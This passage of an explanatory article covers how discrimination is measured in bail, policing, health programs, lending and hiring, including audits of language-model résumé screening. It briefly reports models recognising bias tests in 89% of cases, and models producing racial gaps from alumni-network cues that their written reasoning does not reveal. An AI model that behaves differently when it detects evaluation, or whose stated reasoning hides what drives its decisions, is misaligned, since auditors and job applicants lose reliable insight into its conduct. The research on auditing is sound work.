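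In New York, a conventional model gave Black defendants risk scores 2.5 points (8%) higher than those of White defendants with the same misconduct potential. The new method removed this gap and reduced the average squared prediction error by 12.1%. The improvement in accuracy came from correcting for the missing outcomes, which alone cut the error by about 12.5%. Removing the gap made this improvement slightly smaller, although Arnold and colleagues call the overall result a rare "free lunch". They say the method's legal standing is unclear because it has to use each defendant's race.

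### When the recorded outcome is the wrong one

Random assignment can't correct wrongly recorded outcomes. In the bail studies, misconduct includes new arrests. Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods could have raised Black defendants' measured risk.

Even a perfect prediction can look biased when the outcome is recorded wrongly. Suppose 40 of 100 White defendants and 40 of 100 Black defendants commit a new crime, and a program labels exactly those people as high risk. Police arrest 20 of the White offenders and 30 of the Black offenders. An analyst who treats arrest as the outcome will find that 50% of the high-risk labels were correct for White defendants and 75% for Black defendants, with false positive rates of 25% and 14%. The program will seem too harsh on White defendants, and "correcting" it would mean labelling as high risk more Black defendants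 who commit no new crime.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the best-known real case, a program that American hospitals used to choose patients for extra help with complex illnesses. The program predicted how much each patient's care would cost and used that to measure how much care the patient needed. Its cost predictions were about equally accurate for Black and White patients, so comparing them with recorded costs would have revealed few problems.

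The researchers had medical records for about 6,000 Black and 43,500 White patients at one large hospital, so they could compare health as well as cost. At the score cutoff for automatic enrolment, Black patients had 26% more chronic illnesses than White patients. This was because the health system spent about $1,800 a year less on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Removing the disparity would have raised the Black share of automatically enrolled patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

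Diagnoses are an imperfect measure of health too, since people who see doctors less often may have illnesses nobody has recorded. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore also looked at blood pressure and laboratory results, and again found that Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. Working with the program's manufacturer, they changed the prediction target to a combination of health and cost, which cut the excess of chronic illnesses among Black patients by 84%. This repair was fairly simple because better health data already existed, whereas courts have no comparable record of crimes the police never discovered.

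### Records that begin with a biased decision

Police records usually start when an officer stops someone. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, showed that if race affects whom officers stop, comparing how they treat the people they stopped can hide discrimination. Suppose officers see 1,000 White people and 1,000 Black people who behave identically. They stop everyone they suspect of a serious crime, but they stop people for minor matters only if they are Black:

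| | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped for a serious matter | 100 | 100 |
| Force used | 40 | 50 |
| Stopped for a minor matter | 0 | 200 |
| Force used | 0 | 20 |
| **Force used, all stops** | **40 of 100 (40%)** | **70 of 300 (23%)** |

Officers use force on 30 more Black people than White people, but the rate per stop is much lower for Black people because the needless stops add many encounters in which force is rare. Controlling for the seriousness of the matter would reveal the 10 extra uses of force in serious cases but not the other 20, because the records contain no White people stopped for minor matters to compare them with.

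The New York frisk regression has the same limitation. The White pedestrians in New York's records were more likely to have contraband, and Gaebler and Goel think discrimination in the city's stops is the likely reason. In their own study, they tested only searches, partly because it is unclear whom to count as available for a stop. It could be everyone who lives in an area, everyone there during the day, or only people who spend time outdoors.

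Knox and colleagues derived limits on how large the true racial difference could be, given an estimate of the share of stops of minority civilians that would not have happened if the person had been White. In the example that share is two thirds, but an analyst with only the 400 stop records couldn't know it. When they reanalysed New York's records, they found that the usual method could severely understate discrimination in the use of force. To estimate the share of discriminatory stops, researchers need information from outside police records, such as traffic camera footage of drivers whom officers saw but did not stop.

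## Is a conditional gap the same as the causal effect of group membership?

A conditional gap compares decisions about different people, while the causal effect of group membership compares two possible decisions about the same person, and nobody can observe both. An analyst who treats a conditional gap as a causal effect must therefore make assumptions about what influences what. Experiments require fewer of these assumptions but usually address a narrower question.

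### Splitting a raw gap into three parts

The lender in the earlier age example approves disabled applicants slightly more often than others overall (64% against 62%), but 10 points less often within each age group. Suppose some of those 10 points arise because disability makes it harder to find work. At every age, 80% of applicants without a disability have a full-time job, compared with 60% of disabled applicants. These approval rates are consistent with the earlier totals:

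| | No disability | Disability |
|---|---|---|
| Younger, no job | 26% | 22% |
| Younger, job | 56% | 52% |
| Older, no job | 56% | 52% |
| Older, job | 86% | 82% |

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2022) splits a raw gap like this one into direct, indirect and spurious parts. The direct part is the effect of changing someone's disability status but not their job, which is 4 points in every row. The indirect part is the effect of disability through jobs. Having a job adds 30 points to the approval rate, and disabled people are 20 points less likely to have one, so this part is 6 points. The spurious part comes from age, which influences both disability and approval. Being older adds 30 points to the approval rate, and 80% of disabled applicants are older, compared with 40% of the others, so this part is −12 points. The three parts add up to the raw gap: 4 + 6 − 12 = −2.

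The direct and indirect parts together make up the total effect, P(D = 1 | do(A = 0)) − P(D = 1 | do(A = 1)). Here do(A = 0) means giving everyone the value 0, instead of picking out the people who already have it. Each choice of control captures different parts:

| Held fixed | Gap | Parts included |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −2 points | Direct, indirect and spurious |
| Job | −8 points | Direct and spurious |
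| Age | 10 points | Direct and indirect |
| Age and job | 4 points | Direct |

The parts add up neatly because the lender penalises disability by the same amount in every row. If it penalised only people without jobs, the direct part would depend on which group's employment rate the analyst used, much as the unexplained gap depended on reference rates.

*Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) applies the split to gender and income in the Adult data. The raw gap is about 19 points, of which about 16 are direct. "Direct" means only that the effect doesn't pass through any other variable in the diagram. If employers steered women into worse-paid firms and the data didn't record the firm, the effect of that steering would also count as direct.

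### Hidden causes

A conditional gap equals the direct effect of group membership on the decision only if the analyst has controlled for every other path between them. Controlling for a variable on one of those paths can also open a new path if an unmeasured factor influences both that variable and the decision.

Suppose that half of disabled people and half of everyone else hold a degree. Everyone without a disability has a job, but disabled people have one only if they hold a degree. A lender ignores jobs and approves 90% of graduates and 50% of other people, with each rate 10 percentage points lower for disabled applicants. The analyst's records include jobs but not degrees. Among people with jobs, the lender approves 70% of those without a disability and 80% of disabled people, because all the disabled people with jobs are graduates. The lender therefore seems to favour disabled applicants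 by 10 points when it penalises them by 10. Statisticians call this error collider bias. Comparing all applicants, whether or not they have jobs, would have given the right answer.

### Counterfactual fairness

Matt Kusner and colleagues applied causal reasoning to individual decisions. By their definition, a decision is counterfactually fair if the person would have had the same chance of it in a world where they belonged to the other group:

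P(D_{A=0} = 1 | X = x, A = 1) = P(D_{A=1} = 1 | X = x, A = 1)

Here D_{A=0} is the decision this person would have received if A had been 0. X contains the person's actual features, which might also have been different if A had been 0.

Suppose a disability lowers income by $6,000 a year, and a lender approves anyone who earns at least $30,000. The lender refuses a disabled applicant who earns $28,000, which is $2,000 more than disabled people usually earn. To check whether the refusal is counterfactually fair, an analyst removes the effect of the disability but keeps the applicant's extra $2,000, which gives an income of $34,000. The lender would have approved the applicant at that income, so the refusal is not counterfactually fair. Yet the lender passes the twin test, because it treats everyone with the same income alike.

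Counterfactual fairness counts every effect of group membership, including effects that a lender might have good reason to consider. A variant, path-specific counterfactual fairness, counts only the effects through routes that the analyst regards as unfair. Both require strong assumptions about individuals. *Fair Enough?* (2023) notes that the more finely an analyst tries to measure a causal effect, the less likely ordinary records are to be enough.

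### The same data under different diagrams

The split of the disability gap was based on the assumption that disability makes it harder to find a job. If unemployment instead damages people's health and so causes disability, the approval table would be the same, but the 6 points attributed to the path through jobs would be spurious. The total effect of disability would then be 4 points, not 10. As with the university's programmes, we can't tell from the counts alone which diagram is right.

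Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, compared two causal diagrams using records of 1,000 German loan applicants. Only one diagram had a direct arrow from gender to credit risk. Álvarez fitted a model for each diagram using 700 of the records, then applied both models to the other 300 applicants. The model with the arrow approved 24% of women and 83% of men, while the model without it approved 44% of women and 61% of men. Their decisions differed for 65 applicants.

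Álvarez also used each model to predict what would happen if every applicant were a woman instead of a man. The predicted approval rate fell by 45 points in the model with the arrow and rose by about 10 in the model without it. The data gave little reason to prefer either model. Both were only slightly better than chance at ranking applicants, and the estimated direct effect of gender was about two standard errors from zero. The models made different decisions, so the difference between their results is not purely a matter of how to interpret the same decisions.

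### Changing only the name

Résumé audits like Bertrand and Mullainathan's don't need a causal diagram, because the researchers change only the applicant's name or stated group. In *Systemic Discrimination among Large US Employers*, Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large American employers. A distinctively Black name lowered the chance of a reply by 2.1 percentage points.

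Language models are easier to audit, because a researcher can show them both versions of the same résumé. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) showed 14 models 24,024 pairs of résumés each, for about 6,000 real job adverts, and asked whether to offer each applicant a phone interview. Only pairs with different answers affect the gap. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, offered an interview only to the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs, and only to the one with the Black-sounding name in 443. The difference, 510 of 24,024 pairs, is a gap of 2.1 percentage points in favour of White-sounding names.

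The other 13 models came out in 2024 or later. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, by 1.9 points. Ten of the twelve newer models tested for a gender gap favoured women, by up to 5.8 points. Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations, although they tested only one model from 2023.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found bigger gaps in the same direction. When they gave models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 Sonnet a simple hiring task and told them not to discriminate, the models treated the groups almost equally. When they added realistic details, such as a company's name and culture or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points in favour of Black and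 female candidates, even though the models were still told not to discriminate.

By contrast, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) found no reliable effect in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent five newer models 40,726 requests covering hiring, lending and medical triage. They used 12 basic profiles in each field and 40 names, and asked for ratings, yes-or-no decisions and rankings. None of their 36 planned comparisons was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. Listing a candidate first raised their rank by 0.11 places, at least as much as any measured effect of race on rank.

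These results conflict less than they seem to. In nine of the 13 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested, the gap was either below one point or too small to detect. Vohra and Ravikiran used far fewer applications per model, and their yes-or-no results don't rule out an average gap of a few tenths of a point. They also used short, simple prompts, and the models that Karvonen and Marks tested looked fair with simple prompts too.

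The wording of a job advert can change which group a model favours. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) reports audits that stated each candidate's group explicitly. Some models favoured non-White candidates when adverts used inclusive language, and some put them at a disadvantage when adverts used "cultural fit" language. A single audit therefore can't establish that a model is fair, or which group it favours, for every employer that uses it.

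Experiments can also be confounded. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's checks, rewording the prompt seemed to put Black names at a disadvantage of 0.32 points on a five-point scale, but the Black names in that part of the experiment happened to be on weaker applications. When Vohra and Ravikiran compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording was about 0.01 points.

### How an audit can find nothing while selection rates differ

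A name-swap audit changes only the name on an application, but real applicants' applications differ in other ways too. The hiring software in the 2026 vendor study scored people on how they played games, so changing a name would not have changed anyone's score. The audit would have found zero effect, even though 82 positions showed adverse impact on Black applicants.

A model can respond to clues to race other than the name. Karvonen and Marks added membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Some résumés mentioned Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black colleges, and others mentioned Georgetown or Emory. This alone produced a racial gap, and the models' written reasoning gave no sign of it. Colleges differ in prestige as well as racial makeup, but the gap shrank when Karvonen and Marks neutralised the part of the models' internal activity that tracked race.

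A candidate's name can also have an effect before the final decision. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) varied the names on 1,073 résumés and had language models write nearly a million summaries of them. The names mainly affected the evaluations of candidates in the summaries, not the facts included, and these differences made later hiring decisions less stable. An auditor who gave the final decision-maker identical summaries would miss this effect.

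Finally, a model may recognise that it is being tested for bias. When Vohra and Ravikiran asked models to rank four copies of one application under names of different races, the models ranked them equally every time. When asked what the request was for, the models described it as a fairness or bias test in 89% of cases. But they also ranked the copies equally when these differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood, so the ties don't show that the models were hiding a bias. To get informative rankings, the researchers had to disguise the test by mixing applications of different quality.

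### Direct, systemic and total discrimination

According to Chicago Booth's *We've Been Underestimating Discrimination*, the journalist Michael Hobbes mocked Bhutta and colleagues' mortgage study, complaining that they had found little racism only after removing the influence of every other racist system. *Systemic Discrimination* (Bohren, Hull and Imas, 2025) offers a way to measure both the discrimination a decision-maker adds and the contribution of earlier discrimination.

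One of their examples is an employer who considers criminal records. Suppose Black and White applicants are equally qualified and have behaved the same way, but biased policing has left 30% of the Black applicants and 10% of the White applicants with a record. The employer hires 60% of people without a record and 20% of people with one, whatever their race, so it hires 56% of the White applicants and 48% of the Black applicants.

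Direct discrimination is the difference in treatment between people whose applications are the same, which is zero here. Systemic discrimination is the difference that arises because discrimination elsewhere has changed the applications, which is 8 points. Total discrimination is the whole difference between equally qualified people, and equals the sum of the other two. Other employers looking at the same applicants could produce these results:

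| How the employer treats Black applicants, compared with White applicants with the same record | Direct | Systemic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Hires them 10 points less often | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Hires them 8 points more often | −8 | 8 | 0 |

A name-swap audit measures only the direct column. It would show the last employer discriminating against White applicants, although that employer hires equally qualified people at equal rates. The newer language models that favour Black-sounding names might partly offset earlier discrimination in this way, or they might overcorrect. The audits can't distinguish the two because they have no data on what shaped real applicants' résumés.

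Total discrimination also depends on what counts as "equally qualified". If it means having identical applications, systemic discrimination is zero by definition, so the total equals direct discrimination. If it means being equally good at the job, the total resembles Arnold and colleagues' comparison of defendants with the same misconduct potential. If the analyst treats everyone as equally qualified, the total is the raw gap. Bohren and colleagues argue that researchers should state this choice, since it determines which earlier decisions they are investigating. For example, a researcher studying only the employer needs to hold criminal record fixed, but doing so in a study of the effects of policing would introduce included-variable bias.

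### The iterated audit

Bohren and colleagues developed the iterated audit to measure systemic discrimination. It tests for direct discrimination in an earlier decision and in the final one, and measures how the earlier decision affects the final one. They used it in two field experiments. The figures here come from their October 2024 draft.

In the first, they sent fictitious applications to car companies, a sector where Kline and colleagues had found especially large racial gaps. Among applicants with no work experience, 25.6% of those with White-sounding names got a callback, compared with 13.2% of those with Black-sounding names. With one previous job on the résumé, the rates were 31% and 27%. An audit of experienced applicants alone would therefore have shown a gap of only 4 percentage points, and hidden that Black applicants have more trouble getting experience.

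The size of this hidden effect depends on how many jobs are available. In a survey of 107 hiring managers, respondents estimated that about 55% of callbacks to inexperienced applicants lead to a job offer. At that rate, each application gives a White applicant about a 14% chance of an offer and a Black applicant about 7%. If applications are independent, 26% of White applicants and 14% of Black applicants would get a first job when there are two openings. With eight openings, the median number in the study's areas, the shares would be 70% and 45%. With 40, nearly everyone in both groups would get one. The gap in experience is therefore largest when the number of openings is moderate.

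Bohren and colleagues estimated that, in the median area, total discrimination against applicants in the second round of hiring was nearly twice as large as direct discrimination. This estimate is less certain than the callback rates because it combines them with the survey and a model of how people find jobs. The evidence that experience narrows the racial gap is also fairly weak, because the change is significant only at the 10% level.

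The second experiment tested recommendation letters for jobs in science and technology. Bohren and colleagues gave a language model identical résumés with male or female names and had it write the letters. The letters for men put more emphasis on independence and leadership. The researchers then asked 296 hiring managers to rate candidates with three kinds of application:

| Application | Candidate's name | Letter |
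|---|---|---|
| A | Male | Written for a man |
| B | Female | Written for a man, with the name and pronouns changed |
| C | Female | Written for a woman |

Comparing A with B gives direct discrimination, B with C gives systemic discrimination, and A with C gives the total. The managers' ratings of how likely they were to advance candidates were 0.29 standard deviations lower for C than for A, and 0.27 of that gap was between B and C. The wages they expected to pay were 0.31 standard deviations lower for C than for A, but 0.43 lower for C than for B. The direct wage gap slightly favoured women, though it was too small to distinguish from chance.

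A standard audit would compare only A with B and find almost no difference. The experiment shows that differences in letters can cause a substantial gap, but it doesn't show how large the gap is in real hiring, where people write many of the letters and managers also interview candidates.

An employer who knows about earlier discrimination could try to adjust for it, but this seems difficult. In an experiment reported in a 2023 version of the study, Bohren and colleagues told hiring managers that Black applicants had less work experience partly because of discrimination. The managers still rated the résumés with less experience substantially lower.

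### Can race change while everything else stays the same?

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann objects to isolating race as a cause, arguing that race is a social position made up partly of where people live, how others treat them and what their history means to others. A diagram with an arrow from race to neighbourhood treats the two as separate, as if one could change race first and then see what happens to neighbourhood. Kohler-Hausmann and the philosopher Lily Hu have made a similar argument about sex in machine learning.

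If neighbourhood, schooling and income are part of what race is, holding them fixed removes part of what the analyst wanted to study, and there is no clear line between the direct and indirect effects of race. Similarly, nobody can measure how much being a bishop adds to a chess piece's value while holding its moves fixed, because moving diagonally is what makes it a bishop.

The usual reply is that audits change what an employer believes about an applicant when making the decision, not the applicant's race. A researcher can do this by changing the name on an application and leaving the rest alone. Bohren and colleagues therefore describe audits as measuring the effect of perceived group membership. This is a good defence of audits, because whether an employer would have called back the same application under another name is a clear question, and researchers can observe the answer on average.

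Changing the name on a résumé does not fully answer the objection, because a name conveys more than race. Vohra and Ravikiran note that names also suggest social class, and *AgentFairBench* (2026), another audit of language models, warns that Hispanic names may suggest that someone was born abroad. A new name can also change how the rest of the résumé reads. For example, a White-sounding name above a degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, suggests an unusual student rather than the same student with a different race.

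The reply also gives much less support to the decompositions and to counterfactual fairness. These require an analyst to say what someone's schooling, income and neighbourhood would have been if they had belonged to another race from birth, and no experiment can test the answer. The disability example avoids much of this difficulty, because people can become disabled in mid-career and researchers can compare their incomes before and after.

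## How far can small samples, many groups and missing group data mislead?

An analyst's records are only a sample of an employer's decisions, so the selection rates in them can differ from the employer's long-run rates. Suppose an employer gives every applicant a 50% chance, and 50 people apply from each of two groups. By luck, it might select 28 from one group and 22 from the other, an impact ratio of 0.79. In 26.1% of such samples, the lower rate will be less than four-fifths of the higher one. If everyone's chance is 10%, this happens in 69% of samples, because the employer selects only about five people from each group, and one more or fewer changes the ratio a lot. With 200 applicants per group and a 50% chance, the ratio falls below four-fifths in about 3% of samples.

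Roth, Bobko and Switzer (2006), in *Modeling the behavior of the 4/5ths rule for determining adverse impact*, simulated employers who selected people in two stages from groups with identical abilities. With 200 applicants, 12% of them from a minority group, the four-fifths rule gave false alarms 10% to 35% of the time when the employers were selective. Adding a significance test markedly reduced the number of false alarms.

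Chance can also hide a gap. If the true selection rates are 50% and 35% and each group has 50 applicants, the ratio of the sample rates will be 0.8 or higher nearly 30% of the time.

### Size and significance

*Limitations of the “Four-Fifths Rule” and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness* compares two firms that each hire 30% of men and 20% of women. One has 100 applicants of each sex and the other has ten of each. The impact ratio is 0.67 at both firms, but if the smaller firm had hired one more woman and one fewer man, its gap would have reversed. Even at the larger firm, the gap is only 1.6 times its standard error, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about one time in ten.

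In very large samples, by contrast, even a small gap can be statistically significant. If an employer selects 50% of one group and 48% of another, with 100,000 applicants in each, the gap is 8.9 times its standard error. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the gap, even though the impact ratio is 0.96.

A significance test therefore helps an analyst rule out chance, while a size threshold such as four-fifths shows whether the gap in the sample is large. In a small sample, a few decisions can push the gap across that threshold. Flagging a gap only when it is significant and also crosses the threshold reduces the false-alarm rate for the two fair groups of 50 from 26% to about 6%, but makes real gaps easier to miss. With true rates of 50% and 35%, a significance test on 50 people per group detects the gap only about a third of the time, so a result that isn't significant is weak evidence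 of fairness.

*Using effect size measures to reform the determination of adverse impact* recommends that small differences should not count as evidence of adverse impact, even when they are statistically significant. But the 2-point gap above means that 2,000 fewer people were selected from one group, and statistics can't determine whether that is tolerable.

Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026), in *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, ask the auditor to set a tolerance in advance, then test whether the gap exceeds it. They calculate a lower confidence bound, a figure that the true gap is unlikely to be below. Their calculation is fairly elaborate, but subtracting 1.645 standard errors from the gap gives a simple version. With a tolerance of 5 points, the readings are:

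| Applicants per group | Selection rates | Gap | Lower bound | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 50%, 35% | 15 points | 0 | No gap established |
| 1,000 | 50%, 40% | 10 points | 6.4 points | Gap exceeds the tolerance |
| 100,000 | 50%, 48% | 2 points | 1.6 points | Gap exists, but not shown to exceed the tolerance |

The last reading can mean two things. With 100,000 applicants per group, the true gap is almost certainly below 5 points. With 400 per group and rates of 50% and 42%, the lower bound is 2.2 points, which gives the same reading even though the true gap could easily be 10 points. An auditor should therefore report an upper bound as well.

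Tang and colleagues also distinguish between certifying a violation, where a false accusation does serious harm, and screening for early signs of trouble, where missing a problem may be worse. For certification, their test limits false accusations to a chosen rate, such as 5%, even when the true gap is exactly at the tolerance. For screening, they accept more false alarms near the tolerance to catch more real violations.

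### Many jobs, many false alarms

If an auditor tests 20 fair jobs and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. This is why the 2026 study of a hiring vendor, which tested hundreds of positions, reported adverse impact in fewer of them after correcting for multiple tests.

That correction, the Benjamini–Hochberg method, uses p-values. A p-value is the chance of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the groups' true rates were equal. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) sets out the steps for flagging subgroups. The auditor sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and compares the k-th with 0.05 × k/m. The auditor then finds the last p-value at or below its limit and flags that subgroup and every subgroup earlier in the order.

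Suppose ten jobs have p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.016, 0.019, 0.028 and 0.040, plus four above 0.2. Without a correction, six jobs would count as significant. The first six limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020, 0.025 and 0.030. The fourth p-value is the last one within its limit, so the auditor flags the first four jobs, including the third, even though its p-value of 0.016 is slightly above its limit of 0.015.

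The limits are based on the expected number of false alarms. If all ten jobs were fair, we would expect 0.2 of them to have a p-value of 0.020 or less, which is 5% of the four flagged jobs. The method keeps the expected share of false alarms among flagged jobs to 5%, but it can't identify which flags are false. It also doesn't show that the jobs it leaves out are fair, so some of the vendor's positions that dropped off the list after the correction may still have had real gaps.

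The guarantee is easiest to prove when the tests are independent, as they are for groups that share no members. But some groups overlap, such as women and Black people. *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing* (2023) proves that the guarantee still holds in large samples for overlapping groups if the outcome is yes or no.

### The largest of many gaps

Reporting only the gap between the highest and lowest groups can also mislead, because chance alone tends to widen that gap as the number of groups grows. Suppose an employer selects from ten groups of 100 people each, and everyone has a 50% chance of selection. Each group's rate will typically differ from 50% by about 5 percentage points, and the gap between the highest and lowest rates will average about 15 points, compared with less than 6 if there were only two groups. With ten groups, the lowest rate would be about 42% and the highest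 about 58%. That gives an impact ratio of 0.72, so the employer would usually fail a four-fifths test despite giving everyone the same chance.

An earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*, the audit of language models that varied applicants' names, overlooked this. It compared the spread of scores across six groups with the difference between two runs on the same application. The spread was about 2.4 times as large, which the draft presented as evidence of substantial disparity. But even when the groups are treated identically, six draws from a bell curve have, on average, 2.25 times the spread of two draws.

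They corrected the mistake by comparing the spread across the six groups with a six-group spread built from repeated runs. The spread was then clearly larger than noise in only two of the setups with usable noise estimates, and even in those two no group consistently scored higher. A separate test found small but consistent group differences in four hiring setups, with White male names scoring lowest. The spread comparison did not detect these differences because they were smaller than the models' ordinary variation.

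Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, show that common summaries of disparity across many groups are all biased upward. They recommend using the variance of the groups' rates, because its bias is known exactly. On average, the variance in the sample equals the true variance plus the average sampling variance, so an analyst can subtract the second part:

true variance ≈ observed variance − average of p(1 − p)/n

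Here p is a group's observed rate and n is its size. If the ten groups of 100 had rates with a standard deviation of 7 points, the observed variance would be 49. Subtracting the sampling variance, about 25, leaves 24, which gives a true standard deviation of about 5 points. If the subtraction gives a negative number, the analyst reports zero.

Analysts often estimate uncertainty by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples at random from their data. This adds sampling noise a second time, so Lum and colleagues subtract it twice. They tested the method on 100 simulated groups of 50 people with no true differences between the groups. Intervals that should have contained the true variance 95% of the time never did when the researchers subtracted the noise once or not at all. When they subtracted it twice, the intervals contained the true variance 99.7% of the time.

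Lum and colleagues also trained a model on the Adult income data and compared its true positive rates across race and age groups. The disparities were statistically significant without a correction, but not with the double correction. Some groups were tiny, with the oldest making up only 0.1% of the test data. The corrected variance is a fairer summary than the largest gap, but it does not show which group is worse off. One badly treated group among 40 may also barely change it.

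### Black women and other combined groups

Comparing people by race and then by sex can miss discrimination against people with a particular combination of the two. Suppose an employer has 100 applicants in each of these four groups:

| Selected | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 | **50%** |
| Black | 60 of 100 | 40 of 100 | **50%** |
| **Both races** | **50%** | **50%** | **50%** |

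The employer selects half of Black applicants, half of White applicants, half of men and half of women, but only 40% of Black women, compared with 60% of White women. The impact ratio for Black women relative to White women is therefore 0.67. With 100 people in each group, the gap between the two rates is 2.8 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation. With only 25 in each group, the same gap would be 1.4 times its standard error, which is not statistically significant.

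Dividing people by more characteristics soon makes the groups too small to compare. Himmelreich, Lum and colleagues (2024), in *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness*, count 2,592 combinations of three yes-or-no characteristics, three genders, nine ethnic backgrounds and twelve nationalities, without including age. An audit of 10,000 would have fewer than four people per combination on average.

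One response is to give small groups less weight. Kearns and colleagues proposed multiplying each group's gap by the group's share of the population, which makes the measure easier to estimate. Himmelreich and colleagues object that this lowers the standard for minorities. Suppose a model is right 85% of the time overall but only 15% of the time for a group that makes up 1% of the data. The weighted gap is 0.70 × 0.01 = 0.007, which would pass a limit of 0.01. Doubling the group's share of the data would raise the weighted gap to 0.014, which is over the limit, so a developer could pass by not collecting more data on that group. A group that makes up less than 1% of the data could never exceed the limit, because no gap can be larger than 100 percentage points.

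Himmelreich and colleagues suggest requiring a minimum level of performance for every group and deciding who bears the burden of proof. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 70% and a group has 25 people. If the auditor presumes that the model is fair until the data show otherwise, the model passes with as few as 14 correct predictions, but if the auditor presumes it is unfair, it needs 21. Presuming unfairness gives the developer a reason to collect more data, which seems better when mistakes are serious. However, it could block a good model because few people from a group have used it.

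### When people don't report their group

Many organisations don't know the race of the people they assess, and the hiring-vendor data lacked it for most applicants. Missing race data can distort selection rates as well as shrink the sample.

Suppose a lender approves half of 1,000 White applicants and half of 1,000 Black applicants, then asks everyone about their race. Among White applicants, 40% answer, and the rate is the same for approved and rejected applicants. Among Black applicants, 50% of the rejected answer, but only 30% of the approved do. Among applicants whose race is known, the lender approved 200 of 400 White applicants (50%) and 150 of 400 Black applicants (37.5%). The impact ratio calculated from these records is 0.75, although the true ratio is 1. If approved Black applicants had been more likely to answer than rejected ones, the missing data could have hidden a real gap.

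Auditors can test how sensitive a result is by deleting some known answers and repeating the analysis. *What Must a Fairness Audit Report When Demographic Data Is Incomplete?* (2025) points out that such tests need a baseline, because an audit's recommendation can also change between runs with complete data. If the recommendation changes in 20% of runs with deleted answers and in 18% of runs with complete data, the missing answers have done little harm.

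### Guessing race from names and addresses

American researchers often estimate race with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines census data on surnames and neighbourhoods. In a city that is 20% Black and 80% White, the odds that a resident is Black are 1 to 4. If a surname is four times as common among Black residents as among White residents, the odds for someone with that name are 1 to 1. If Black residents are also three times as likely as White residents to live in that person's neighbourhood, the odds rise to 3 to 1, a probability of 75%. The calculation assumes that surname and neighbourhood are unrelated among people of the same race.

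When an analyst infers race from surnames, the measured gap in approval rates can be wrong even if the probabilities are accurate. Suppose a lender approves 40% of Black applicants and 60% of White applicants, regardless of surname. Half of the applicants have surnames that make them 80% likely to be Black, and the other half have surnames that make them 20% likely to be Black. The lender approves 44% of the first half and 56% of the second. If the analyst assigns everyone to their most likely race, the measured gap is 12 points instead of 20. If the analyst instead counts each person in the first half as 80% Black and 20% White, and does the reverse for the second half, the estimated approval rates are 46.4% for Black applicants and 53.6% for White applicants, a gap of 7.2 points.

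Chasalow, Dasanaike and Imai (2026) prove in *ℓBISG* that when people within one area are assigned to their most likely race, the measured gap equals the true gap times one minus the sum of the two misclassification rates. In the example, this is 20 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 12. In Florida's voter records, where people report their own race, misclassification under this method overstated the White share of voters by 5.8 percentage points and understated the Black share by 2.2 points.

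Inferring race can also inflate the measured gap. Analysts sometimes assign a race only when its probability is high, and leave everyone else out. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (2018) shows that this method is often likely to overestimate disparities. Suppose half of Black applicants live in mostly Black neighbourhoods, where a lender approves 40% of applicants, and half of White applicants live in mostly White neighbourhoods, where it approves 70%. Everyone else lives in mixed neighbourhoods, where it approves 60% of both races. The true approval rates are 50% and 65%, a gap of 15 points. If analysts assign a race only to people outside the mixed neighbourhoods, they will measure a gap of 30 points.

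*Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed* (McCartan, Fisher and colleagues, 2023) uses surnames to undo the shrinkage. In the earlier surname example, the two halves differ by 60 percentage points in their share of Black applicants and by 12 points in their approval rates. If surnames affect approval only through race, the racial gap must be 12/0.6 = 20 points, which is the true gap. The paper's method makes this kind of comparison with thousands of surnames, among people in the same area.

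McCartan and colleagues tested the method on North Carolina voter records, which include self-reported race. Black voters were 54.6 percentage points more likely than White voters to be registered as Democrats. The most popular estimate based on names and addresses put the gap at only 24.1 points, while the new method gave 48.5. However, the new method depends on surnames having no effect of their own among people of the same race and area, so it is a poor choice for studying employers who react to the names themselves.

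BISG also requires tables of how common each surname is in each group, and few countries have them. Chasalow and colleagues replace the tables with lists of typical names, which a language model can write. With American voter records, their lists gave nearly the same estimates of racial gaps as the census tables. They also tested the lists on religious groups in Lebanon, where the standard method would not work.

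### Bounds instead of a single figure

An analyst who doesn't want to rely on such assumptions can calculate every gap that fits the data. Suppose a bank approves the 90% of nurses who have enough savings, and the census shows that 20% of nurses belong to an ethnic minority, but the bank doesn't know which ones. If all the refused nurses belong to the minority, the bank approves 50% of minority nurses and 100% of the others. If none of them do, it approves 100% of minority nurses and 87.5% of the others. The data therefore fit a 50-point gap against the minority, a 12.5-point gap in its favour and everything in between.

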